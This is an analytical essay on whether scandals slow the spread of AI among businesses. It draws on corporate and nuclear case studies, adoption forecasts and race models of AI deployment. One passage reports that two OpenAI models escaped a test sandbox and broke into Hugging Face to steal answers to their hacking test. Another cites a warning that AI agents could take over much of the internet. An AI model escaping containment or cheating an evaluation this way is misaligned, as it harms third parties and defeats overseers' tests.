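In 2001 Arthur Andersen was the fourth-largest accounting firm in the United States, with revenue of more than $9 billion worldwide. It audited Enron, an energy company that collapsed in December of that year after hiding its debts. Andersen's staff had shredded Enron documents, and in March 2002 a grand jury charged the firm with obstructing justice. Andersen then had about 2,400 American public companies as audit clients, according to *Public Accounting Firms*, a study by the GAO, the investigative office of the US Congress.

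A jury convicted Andersen on 15 June. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, announced that the firm would stop auditing public companies by 31 August (SEC, 2002). Andersen had once employed 85,000 people, but by August it had "a few offices" left, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Andersen Says Goodbye to Accounting*.

*Who Cares about Auditor Reputation?* (Barton, 2005) found that about 95% of the Arthur Andersen clients in its sample did not switch auditors until after the firm was indicted in 2002. Auditors ought to be more vulnerable to scandal than almost any other business, because companies pay them largely so that investors will believe their accounts, and a disgraced auditor can't provide that. In mid-March, just before the charge became public, Knowledge at Wharton reported that clients were leaving "in droves", including Merck, Delta Air Lines and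 FedEx. It cited one count of at least 25 departures and another of 34, which was 1.4% of the total.

Timing partly explains why the clients had not left sooner. The indictment came only about three months after Enron's bankruptcy, when many companies were still finishing their 2001 accounts. David Larcker, an accounting professor at Wharton, pointed out that companies usually choose their auditors at that time of year. Some of the 95% would probably have left that spring even without a criminal charge.

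The charge made leaving urgent for every client. Accountancy Age's *Andersen admits end of audit practice* (2002) reported that Andersen itself acknowledged a conviction would be grounds for automatic suspension from practicing before the regulator. American public companies must have audited accounts, so a client that stayed risked having no valid auditor. This is the case in the last row of the earlier table, where the risk is large enough to justify almost any switching cost.

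The SEC also made switching easier. It told companies to decide for themselves whether to keep Andersen, and let them meet the filing deadline with unaudited accounts if they provided audited ones within 60 days. Companies preparing to go public did not get this extra time.

GAO's survey of large companies confirms that changing auditors was a burden. Of the 147 companies that answered, 81% said it would be easy to find candidates to replace their auditor, but 92% expected the transition to be difficult. Among those that had changed auditors since 1987, 29 said a reason was that their auditor was going out of business, and only nine cited its reputation. Companies could choose more than one reason, and some had left firms other than Andersen, but Andersen's collapse must account for most of the 29.

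Half of the 34 former Andersen clients in the survey avoided part of the cost of switching by moving to the firm that their Andersen partner had joined. GAO also traced 1,085 Andersen clients that switched between October 2001 and December 2002, and 938 of them chose one of the four remaining big firms. The scandal could not reduce demand for audits, because the law requires them.

Companies that had to worry about what investors would think of an Andersen signature left first. Barton found that the earliest to leave had more analysts and press coverage, more institutional shareholders and larger recent sales of shares or bonds. His measures of conflict between managers and investors, such as debt levels, did not predict who left.

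Prosecutors and the regulator therefore did most of the damage to Andersen, and the loss of its clients put it out of business before any court could reconsider the case. By the time the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, Andersen had no audit business left. It might have failed anyway, since Enron's investors and creditors were suing it for enormous sums. But there is no sign that it was already in decline. In 2001 it had paid a $7 million penalty over its audits of the rubbish-collection company Waste Management, and it was still one of the five biggest accounting firms when Enron collapsed.

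### Cruise and Waymo

Regulators stopped the robotaxi company Cruise even faster. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car ran into her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits. It judged the cars unsafe and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Two days later Cruise withdrew its driverless cars nationwide.

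General Motors stopped funding Cruise, the robotaxi company it controlled, in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion on it. GM blamed growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

Riders had almost no opportunity to abandon Cruise, because the suspension came three weeks after the accident. They were also individuals, so the case is better evidence about regulators and owners than about business buyers. Some of Cruise's problems began before the accident. It was losing hundreds of millions of dollars a quarter, and in August 2023 the department told it to halve its San Francisco fleet after a collision with a fire engine. But Cruise was still launching in new cities until October. The suspension left General Motors with an expensive business that earned nothing, and the company gave up on it 14 months later.

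The accident does not seem to have harmed the technology as a whole. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, kept operating in San Francisco. It was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024, and Fortune reported in November 2026 that it was giving more than half a million a week. Cruise's absence may have helped Waymo by removing its only direct competitor in the city. Waymo might have grown even faster without the accident, but nobody can measure that.

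On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. It stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but its cars were still carrying passengers on city streets a week later.

California's two orders differed mainly in scope, taking away Cruise's whole driverless service but only part of Waymo's. The injury explains some of the difference. So does Cruise's conduct afterward, because a regulator that doubts a company's account of one accident has little reason to trust its accounts of others. Waymo also had years of favorable crash data. By its own analysis, its cars had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

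### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. People often say that the accident ended the growth of nuclear power in the United States, and public opinion did turn against building more plants. Just before the accident, 53% of Americans approved of building more and 29% were opposed, according to a poll quoted in The Wilson Quarterly's *Atomic Energy 1945-1985*. Afterward opponents were in the majority for the first time.

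Electricity companies, the customers for reactors, had almost stopped buying them before the accident. US orders peaked at 41 in 1973, fell to two in 1978 and reached zero in 1979, according to Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*.

Time attributed the fall to slower growth in demand for electricity and to building costs that had more than doubled because of both inflation and stricter regulation. The average plant took about seven years to build in 1970 and twelve by the end of the decade. A company that ordered a reactor in 1978 would have had to borrow for twelve years to meet demand that might never develop.

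Cancellations began before the 1979 accident. By The Wilson Quarterly's count, electricity companies cancelled 40 reactors in the four years before it and 61 in the six or so years after, around ten a year in both periods. According to Hultman and Koomey (2013), 40% of all US cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. The steady rate slightly understates the change, because fewer orders were left to cancel each year.

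Most of the nuclear plants cancelled after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident were already in trouble. Koomey notes in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause of US nuclear power's woes?* that companies eventually cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973. He allows that the accident may have sped up the decline somewhat. If so, it most likely did so through regulation, since the government added safety requirements after 1979 that raised the cost of plants still under construction.

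Poberejsky and Gex (2024) give the accident a much larger role. In *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, they argue that it halted the growth of the reactor fleet, held back nuclear physics, and led to 2.3 million premature deaths from the burning of other fuels. Their starting point, the government's old goal of 1,000 plants by 2000, is a poor counterfactual because the industry would have needed dozens of orders a year to reach it and had received two in 1978.

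The accident at Three Mile Island did little to make nuclear power less useful, as the plant's undamaged reactor shows. According to Physics Today, its owner restarted it in 1985, and it supplied more than 800,000 homes until it closed in 2019. The magazine attributes the wider decline of American nuclear plants to causes including cheap natural gas and slow growth in demand. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the reactor's power for 20 years if the owner brought it back into service.

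### Nuclear power after Fukushima

The 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant had a much clearer effect. An earthquake and tsunami that March knocked out the plant's cooling, and three reactors melted down. World nuclear generation fell by about a tenth between 2010 and 2012, and Japan and Germany accounted for essentially all of the fall.

Governments made the decision in both countries. Japan had 54 reactors before the accident. All were shut by May 2012, because the authorities would not let the electricity companies restart reactors that had stopped for routine inspection. The companies wanted to run them, since they had to import expensive fuel instead. The first reactor restarted under new safety rules in 2015, and only 14 had restarted by the end of 2024.

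Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors in 2011 and the last three in 2023. Much of this would have happened without the Fukushima accident, because a 2002 law had already limited how long the reactors could run, and the last would have closed in about 2022. In late 2010 the government gave them an average of 12 more years, but it withdrew the extension after the accident. Fukushima therefore ended German nuclear power more than a decade earlier than planned in January 2011, but at almost the same time as planned in 2009.

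Elsewhere the effect was small or temporary. China stopped approving new plants for about a year and a half, then resumed, and has since built more reactors than any other country. American regulators licensed two new reactors in Georgia less than a year after the Fukushima accident. The Georgia reactors cost more than twice the original estimate and entered service about seven years late, which has probably discouraged other American buyers more than the accident did. World nuclear generation set a record in 2024.

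### What the collapses have in common

| Case | What stopped the purchases | Decline before the event | Where buyers turned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arthur Andersen | A criminal charge, then the loss of its right to audit public companies | None visible | Mostly the four remaining big firms |
| Cruise | A suspended permit, then its owner's refusal to keep paying | Heavy losses, while the service was still expanding | Waymo, taxis and ride-hailing |
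| US reactor orders | Rising costs and weak demand | 95% of the fall from the 1973 peak | Coal, and later gas |
| Japanese reactors | Government and regulators | Little | Imported fuel |
| German reactors | Government | A phase-out law from 2002 | Renewables and coal |

An official decision caused the loss of customers in every case except the American reactors, where the business had already failed on cost. None of these cases involved large numbers of customers giving up a product that was still legal, available and competitively priced. The nearest exception is the small group of highly visible companies that left Andersen before the indictment to protect their own standing with investors.

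Officials could act more easily where buyers had alternatives. There were four other large accounting firms, and San Francisco had plenty of taxis. The authorities could not have closed all five big auditors, because every public company would then have broken the law. Japan is harder to explain, because it shut its reactors even though the alternatives were expensive. It has been reopening them slowly ever since.

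Concealment made the official response harsher for Andersen and Cruise. Prosecutors charged Andersen with destroying evidence about Enron, which was easier to prove than that it had done a bad audit. California's complaint against Cruise covered both the accident and the company's account of it. Boeing had also misled its regulator, but the regulator grounded one model and let the company keep selling others. Shutting Boeing down would have left the world's airlines with a single large supplier.

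These are also among the most famous collapses, so they can't be used to estimate how often scandals destroy a vendor. A company could meet every condition present in these cases and still survive.

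## What should a forecast of AI diffusion assume about scandals?

Before adding a scandal to a forecast, a forecaster needs a picture of how adoption would grow without one. The usual choice is the logistic curve, an S-shaped path with the equation

dp/dt = r p(1 − p)

where p is the share of firms that have adopted, t is time in years and r is the speed of spread. Growth is slow at the start, when there are few adopters for other firms to copy, and slow again at the end, when few firms are left to join. It peaks when half have adopted. Firms don't adopt only by copying each other, since some buy AI because a salesperson calls or a price falls, but the curve is simple and fits the data so far fairly well.

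### How fast is AI spreading?

If all firms eventually adopt, the odds of adoption, p/(1 − p), grow by the same factor every year on a logistic curve, and r is the natural logarithm of that factor. Ramp's adoption rate rose from 43.8% in September 2025 to 55.9% in September 2026. The odds rose from 0.78 to 1.27, a factor of 1.63, so r is about 0.49 a year. The curve predicts a rise of 1.0 points in October 2026, and Kharazian reported a rise of 1 point, to 56.8%.

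The choice of starting month matters because September 2025 was a low point. Ramp's *Are we in an AI bubble?* (2025) put that month's rate 0.7 points below August's. Measured from August 2025 to August 2026 instead, r was only 0.43.

The Census Bureau's survey provides a check from a very different sample. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, gives the survey's longest series under one question wording, Allen gives the growth in the final year of that wording, and Kent Applied gives the figures under the broader question.

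| Series | Period | Adoption rate | Implied r |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ramp | September 2025 to September 2026 | 43.8% to 55.9% | 0.49 |
| Ramp | August 2025 to August 2026 | 44.5% to 55.2% | 0.43 |
| Census, producing goods or services | September 2023 to late 2025 | 3.7% to about 10% | about 0.5 |
| Census, producing goods or services | Year to September 2025 | 5.7% to 9.6% | 0.56 |
| Census, any business function | November 2025 to early October 2026 | 17.3% to 24.6% | 0.50 |

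Ramp's customers are much further along the adoption curve than US firms in general, but both groups seem to be moving along it at about the same speed. At r = 0.5, the Census rate would reach Ramp's current level around the middle of 2029. Growth differs between firms, though. In the Census data that Willison plotted, use at firms with 250 or more employees rose from about 30% at the start of 2026 to 40.7% in October, which implies an r of roughly 0.7.

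Some firms may never adopt. If adoption can rise only to a ceiling K, the equation becomes dp/dt = r p(1 − p/K), and the r estimated from Ramp's year of data depends on K.

| Ceiling | r | September 2027 | September 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.49 | 67.3% | 77.0% |
| 90% | 0.55 | 66.5% | 74.7% |
| 80% | 0.65 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 70% | 0.86 | 63.3% | 67.0% |

The assumed ceiling on adoption changes a forecast little in the first year but a lot by the second. For Ramp's index, a ceiling of 80% or 90% seems more plausible than 100%, because the index doesn't count firms that use only free tools as adopters. The information sector, which has the highest adoption, may already be near its limit. Its rate was 79.9% in September 2026, slightly lower than in August.

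Growth should slow even without a scandal. If adoption has a ceiling of 100%, Ramp's monthly gain would fall from 1.0 points to 0.7 by September 2028, and with an 80% ceiling it would fall to 0.4. A forecaster who extended the 2026 trend in a straight line could easily blame that slowdown on a scandal in the news at the time.

### Three shocks

Suppose a scandal breaks in September 2026, when adoption is 55.9%, r is 0.49 and the ceiling is 100%.

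In the mildest case, customers move from one vendor to another, which leaves p and the forecast unchanged. Some customers might give up AI instead, but few depend on a single supplier. Since 43.8% of Ramp's firms paid Anthropic, at most 12.1% paid for AI without paying Anthropic. So if OpenAI had closed and none of its customers had replaced it, adoption would have fallen by at most 12.1 points, even though 40.6% of firms were paying OpenAI.

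A scandal might also frighten firms into waiting. If adoption stops growing for three months and then resumes at its old speed, it will be 3.0 points below the no-scandal path when the halt ends, and it will reach every later level three months late. With an 80% ceiling on adoption, the gap is 2.6 points.

The most damaging possibility is a lasting cut in r, which could happen if buyers permanently demanded more checks before each purchase. If r falls by 20%, every wait becomes 25% longer.

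| | No scandal | Three-month halt | r lower by 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2027 | 67.3% | 64.6% | 65.2% |
| September 2028 | 77.0% | 74.8% | 73.4% |
| September 2029 | 84.5% | 82.8% | 80.3% |
| First month at 75% or more | July 2028 | October 2028 | December 2028 |
| First month at 90% or more | October 2030 | January 2031 | October 2031 |

A year after the scandal, adoption is lower under the halt than under the cut in r, but by the second year it is lower under the cut. The cut delays 75% adoption by five months and 90% adoption by a year.

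In this example, new customers replace those who leave during the halt, so adoption stays flat. It would fall if sign-ups stopped completely. Ramp found that more than 80% of companies subscribed to AI products in 2024 were still subscribed at the end of the year. If 20% of adopters leave each year and nobody replaces them for three months, adoption drops to 52.9%, about six points below the no-scandal path, and the delay doubles to six months.

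### Which shock have real scandals resembled?

Most scandals at AI companies look like the first shock, if they had any effect. Firms added suppliers after OpenAI's board crisis, and adoption kept rising through the Pentagon disputes. CrowdStrike's outage resembles a partial halt, but only at one vendor. The company's new business fell by almost a third and took about a year to recover, but there is no sign that companies stopped buying security software in general.

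Governments imposed the halts that covered a whole technology. China, for example, paused reactor approvals for about a year and a half after the Fukushima accident. The closest thing to a lasting cut in r is Japan's slow return to nuclear power, which also followed official decisions.

There are very few cases to generalize from. Customers could keep buying after Cambridge Analytica, the CrowdStrike outage, the two AWS outages, the Claude outages, OpenAI's board crisis, the ChatGPT boycott and Grok's scandals. None of these eight episodes led to a visible, lasting slowdown across the category. But even if they were independent and any such slowdown would have been obvious, zero in eight is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as 31%. Only four involved AI vendors, and zero in four is compatible with a rate as high as 53%.

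The record rules out the idea that scandals usually stop a technology from spreading, but not that they sometimes slow it by a few months. The AI cases all happened during one boom, and a scandal that halved adoption growth in Ramp's data for six months would probably have gone unnoticed.

### Cost, weak returns and other brakes

Differences between industries are far larger than any plausible effect of a scandal. In September 2026, 79.9% of the information firms in Ramp's data paid for AI, compared with 33.0% of the hotels and restaurants. At r = 0.49, a sector would need more than four years to go from 33.0% to 79.9%. The St. Louis Fed concluded from Ramp's data that industry matters much more than firm size. AI is presumably more useful to a software company than to a restaurant, and the software company's staff are probably better prepared to use it, but the adoption figures can't separate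 these causes.

Weak returns also slow adoption. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. McKinsey's 2026 survey was a little more favorable, with 37% of respondents crediting AI with some improvement in operating profit, according to Benaich.

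Disappointed customers can slow diffusion a great deal. Ramp reported that in 2022, barely half of the companies that subscribed to an AI product still had it at the end of the year. If half of today's adopters left every year, vendors would have to win back or replace 28% of all Ramp's firms annually to keep adoption level. At the 2024 departure rate of under 20%, they have to win back or replace 11% at most. The improvement in retention since 2022 therefore prevents the loss of about 17 points of adoption a year or more, compared with the three points that would be lost in a three-month halt.

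JPMorganChase found that falling costs made it easier for small businesses to start using AI, but for the heaviest users, total bills have become a problem. According to Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* (2026), Uber spent its entire 2026 AI budget in four months, and its president, Andrew Macdonald, then questioned whether the money was well spent. Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026) noted that such complaints come from early adopters, while most of the economy has barely started using AI. Their disappointment would affect the adoption rate only if they gave up AI altogether or discouraged other firms.

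Skills shortages and regulation probably slow adoption too, but good estimates of how much are hard to find. The narrow question on AI use that the Census Bureau asked until 2025 doesn't help, because it did not cover firms' reasons for holding back.

Adoption sometimes dips for no clear reason. The fall in September 2025 looked like the effect of a scandal across the whole category. OpenAI's share fell by 0.9 percentage points, Anthropic's hardly moved, and adoption fell or stayed flat in every industry except technology and restaurants. Ramp did not link the fall to any scandal, and in October adoption was back above its August level.

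### Spending can fall while adoption rises

The adoption rate counts every firm equally, so it may barely change even if AI companies' revenue falls sharply. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses supply 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive from Ramp's customers. If that means 1% of the firms paying for AI, it is about 475 companies. If 48 of them stopped buying AI because of a scandal, Ramp's adoption rate would fall by 0.06 points, probably too little to notice, but the two vendors would lose about 8% of their revenue from Ramp's customers.

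Those companies might well react to a scandal together. Kharazian describes them as mostly venture-backed firms in technology, finance and technical services, so they share investors and follow the same news. A leak of customers' source code, for instance, would worry nearly all of them. A forecast of AI revenue should therefore allow for a larger effect from scandals than a forecast of adoption should.

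Adoption is also a poor measure of how much a firm uses AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57% of the US firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions, such as marketing or IT. A scandal could stop a firm from extending AI to a fourth function, but the firm would still count as an adopter.

Spending is also an imperfect measure of AI use because it depends on the price of tokens as well as the number bought. In the four weeks to 23 October 2026, firms in Ramp's token-tracking sample bought 37.1% more tokens but spent only 8.9% more, so the average price per token must have fallen by about 21%. If a scandal had halved the growth in tokens, with the same fall in price, spending would have dropped by about 6% even though firms were using more AI than four weeks earlier. Token counts are therefore the better place to start when looking for a scandal's effect on use.

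### How have recent forecasts fared?

Forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

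Most of the large forecasting errors concerned what AI can do. Todd predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September. Forecasts of business use were much closer. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and it assisted with 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. Todd's median forecast that frontier AI companies would have revenue of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

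These results are weak evidence that forecasters aren't overlooking a strong effect of scandals on adoption. The 18 months included the ChatGPT boycott, the Claude outages and both of Grok's scandals. If forecasters had missed a large slowdown in adoption, their predictions of use and revenue should have been too high. But the models' faster progress could have more than offset the slowdown.

Businesses have predicted their own AI use fairly well. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, compared the share of firms in the Census survey that expected to use AI within six months with the share using it six months later. Adoption was slower than expected at first, then faster, and recently about as expected.

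TechInformed (2026) reported that in the third quarter of 2023, firms' survey answers implied that the share using AI would grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%. For the last quarter of 2025, the gap between expected and actual use was only about one percentage point. The policy research group EIG found that firms had also correctly anticipated a change in the pace of adoption in early 2025.

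The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* found that the average error in firms' expectations was within two percentage points. At the Census survey's current rate of about 25%, a scandal that stopped all growth for three months would leave adoption about 2.3 points lower than it would otherwise be, so the ordinary error in firms' expectations is nearly as large as the effect of such a scandal.

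### A default assumption

By default, a forecast should assume that a scandal at one AI vendor has no lasting effect on the share of firms using AI and delays adoption by zero to three months. In Ramp's index, the delay would lower adoption by zero to three points at first, and the gap would shrink later. Because there are few past cases, the forecast should also include a 10% chance that a scandal causes a lasting 20% cut in r, which lowers expected adoption in September 2028 by about 0.4 points. The 10% is a judgment, since the eight past cases are consistent with any probability from zero to 31%.

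A forecast of the vendor's own sales needs a wider range, from no loss to the loss of a fifth of one year's new business. CrowdStrike lost roughly a fifth of the new business it could have expected in the year after its outage, while OpenAI had no visible loss after its board crisis.

Government-ordered stops need a separate term, because they have done far more damage than customers' own reactions. A simple version is

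expected delay per year = q × s × d

where q is the yearly chance of an order, s is the share of new adoption that it blocks and that cannot go to another supplier, and d is how long it lasts. With invented values of 5%, one half and 12 months, the expected delay is 0.3 months a year.

The average is less informative than the worst case. If an order stopped all new adoption for 18 months, the length of China's pause in approving reactors, Ramp's rate in September 2028 would be 61.8% instead of 77.0%. A forecaster should present this as a separate scenario. Most orders would block much less adoption, because buyers have alternatives. For example, when the US government briefly blocked the release of Claude Fable 5, firms could still buy Anthropic's older models and everything its rivals sold, so s was close to zero.

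Firms' expectations in the Census survey would probably give the earliest warning that the default is wrong. If the share expecting to use AI within six months fell by more than two points while current use held steady, the change in firms' plans would exceed their usual error. The forecaster would have to rule out a change in the question's wording, which could produce the same pattern.

The sign to look for in Ramp's data is slower growth at Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI together that lasts at least three or four months, since the September 2025 dip reversed within a month. Annual retention well below 80% would be more serious, because existing users would be giving up AI as well as new ones holding back. If the top 1% of spenders bought fewer tokens, that would be a reason to lower a revenue forecast at once, even if adoption was still rising.

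## Does weak punishment by customers increase the pressure to deploy AI early?

Critics worry that customers' willingness to forgive failures adds to deployment pressure, the competitive push to release an AI system before its safeguards are ready. They argue that early release wins customers and that AI companies know customers seldom leave after a failure, so companies release models too soon instead of spending longer on safeguards.

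### Customers after the Hugging Face breach

The claim that customers seldom leave fits most of the record, including a more alarming failure in July 2026. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, escaped from a closed test environment and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the hacking test they were taking. Hugging Face had contained the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its test.

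OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July. The share of Ramp's firms paying OpenAI fell by 0.2 percentage points in August, then rose by 1.1 in September. According to a report quoted by Willison, OpenAI's annualized revenue rose 35% in the quarter to date because of the launch of GPT-5.6. Growth from the launch could have hidden some business lost because of the breach. The breach harmed Hugging Face rather than OpenAI's customers, who had little reason of their own to leave.

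It is harder to show that AI companies expect such mild reactions, because none has published its reasoning. They have detailed records of who cancels, so they probably know more than outsiders do about how customers react. The best hint comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), who writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when job candidates tell rival companies they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, the rivals "almost without fail" take more interest in that practice. He writes that customers "sometimes" have a similar effect.

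The evidence that early release wins customers is mixed. New models brought Anthropic many customers in 2024 and 2025, but mainly because they were better rather than early. Claude Fable 5 was the strongest model on the market when Anthropic released it in June 2026, but Ramp concluded that most businesses did not think the extra performance was worth the price. This is an imperfect test, since the government made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 three days after launch.

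### How large a loss would deter an early release?

Suppose a month's head start is worth V to a company, releasing early raises the chance of a serious failure by Δp, and a failure would cost the company L. Early release pays if

V > Δp × L

so the company will wait only if L is greater than V ÷ Δp. If the head start is worth $200 million and the extra risk is two percentage points, a failure would have to cost more than $10 billion. These inputs are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them.

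| Value of the head start | Added chance of failure | Loss needed to deter release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $200 million | 2 points | $10 billion |
| $200 million | 0.5 points | $40 billion |
| $200 million | 10 points | $2 billion |
| $1 billion | 2 points | $50 billion |
| $20 million | 2 points | $1 billion |

Customers' reactions have rarely cost a company $10 billion. CrowdStrike's outage cost it about $200 million of new recurring revenue, but CrowdStrike is much smaller than the leading AI companies, so the proportion of business it lost is a better guide. A two-percentage-point risk of losing a fifth of a year's new business, as CrowdStrike did, has an expected cost of 0.4% of that business, or about a day and a half of sales. If a month's lead brings in more than that, a customer reaction on CrowdStrike's scale would not deter a company from deploying early.

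A larger customer reaction would be costly. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was running at $68 billion a year, so losing 15% of it for a year would cost about $10 billion. If 1% of its customers supply 80% of its revenue, as Kharazian estimates for Ramp's firms, a fifth of those customers could cause that loss by leaving. The loss of profit would be smaller, especially if Anthropic could sell the freed computing power to someone else.

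Regulators and courts have imposed bigger losses than customers have. Facebook paid the FTC $5 billion, and Boeing's fines, compensation and legal fees after the 737 MAX crashes came to about $21 billion. An order to stop selling can cost a company more than a fine, but only if it lasts long enough. If the June 2026 order had stopped all of Anthropic's sales for 19 days, instead of sales of just two models, the company would have lost about $2.4 billion in revenue.

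Anthropic reportedly sought a valuation of nearly $1 trillion when it filed to go public. At that valuation, a 1% fall in its share price, which can happen in an afternoon, would erase about $10 billion. But the fall would reflect the other losses investors expect, so adding it to them would count the same harm twice. Facebook's shares also recovered from the Cambridge Analytica scandal within about two months, and managers who expect a similar recovery have less reason to fear a fall.

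Staff may be the strongest deterrent to early deployment, because an AI company could hardly survive without them. OpenAI's employees threatened to quit in November 2023 to bring back Sam Altman, but staff have made no comparable threat over the release of a model.

A company also can't lose more than it is worth. Under the first row of the table, a start-up valued at $2 billion would release early whatever the consequences, because no failure could cost it $10 billion.

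People outside the company may lose much more than the company does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that within six to 12 months a group of AI agents like those in the Hugging Face breach, but more capable, could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If an early release raised the chance of $200 billion of damage by two percentage points, the expected harm to others would be $4 billion, 20 times the company's gain.

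### The race model and the cost of failure

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; final version 2016) presents the best-known model of this problem. Several teams compete to build a powerful AI first. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so safety slows a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

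A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. The number e, called "enmity", measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Take the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of n teams cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway 1/n of the time, and in those cases it now has an extra risk ε of disaster, which costs ε/n. The two balance when

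s = μ/(en)

or at full safety if that is greater than 1. The table gives the chance of disaster with μ = 1, in this case and in two others that Armstrong and colleagues solved.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

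Disaster is more likely here when there are more rivals, more enmity between them, and more information about each other's progress. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. AI companies can follow each other's progress through public benchmarks, which puts them closer to the high-information case in the right-hand column.

The payoff of 0 is the same for everyone, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, so the team that causes the disaster suffers no more than the others. Customers who left that team, or courts that fined it, would change the result. Suppose the culprit also loses F, measured against a prize worth 1. The same reasoning then gives

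s = (F + μ(1 + F)/n)/(e + F)

With five teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, a penalty of a tenth of the prize cuts the chance of disaster from 80% to 71%. A penalty of half the prize cuts it to 47%, and one equal to the prize cuts it to 30%. Only a penalty of four times the prize brings it to zero. On these assumptions, weak punishment makes the race more dangerous than strong punishment would, but moderate punishment would still leave it dangerous.

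Other race models make different assumptions about who bears the harm. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the risk falls only on the developer that ignores safety, roughly as it would if customers punished that developer strongly. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) instead assumes that a catastrophe would harm all the competitors, and finds that this does not deter them, however large the catastrophe is. The intuition is that a company that holds back can still suffer a catastrophe its rival causes.

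All these models greatly simplify the AI business. Armstrong and colleagues describe a single race with one winner, but AI companies release models every few months and the lead has changed more than once. A company that loses one round can win the next, so real enmity is probably well below 1 for most releases. It might be much higher if companies believe the next model will help build all the later ones.

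### Why easy switching cuts both ways

Ramp argues that firms can switch AI models much more easily than the software they use for sales records or payroll. This could increase the pressure to deploy early, because a company with a better model can win customers within weeks, though it can also lose them just as fast.

Suppose releasing a month early wins customers who pay $100 million a month but adds two percentage points to the risk of a large loss. If the customers stay for three years, the lead is worth $3.6 billion, so only a loss above $180 billion would deter an early release. If they leave after two months, the lead is worth $200 million and the threshold falls to $10 billion.

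When customers can switch easily, a company also loses more revenue by releasing a model late. The $200 million in the example is about 3.5% of Anthropic's monthly revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so a company of that size could lose as much by delaying a model if that share of its customers' spending moved to a rival for one month.

Customers can punish a company quickly when it is easy to switch to a competitor. After the Hugging Face breach, many of OpenAI's customers already had an Anthropic account and could have moved their work in a day. Few seem to have done so, which suggests that the smaller firms Ramp covers, at least, were probably not very worried. Large companies that have built software around one model would find it harder to switch.

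### What AI companies did in 2026

The clearest case of a company giving up an early release is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to sell the model generally, because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Instead, the company gave a small group of partners access for defensive work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) notes that its safety policy did not require the restriction. Willison, an independent software developer, wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* that the restriction sounded necessary to him.

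The decision probably cost Anthropic less than it would have cost most companies. The company was already short of computing power and turning customers away, so it could make up for the lost sales with its existing models. Two months later it released Fable 5, a model of the same class with stronger safeguards. It had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before the launch.

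Anthropic was quicker to use Mythos Preview internally. It made an early version widely available to staff on 24 February, after a 24-hour safety review. This was its first such review, which suggests that earlier models faced even less scrutiny before internal use. Customers have almost no influence over this stage because they don't know which models a company is using internally. The Hugging Face breach also began in an internal test.

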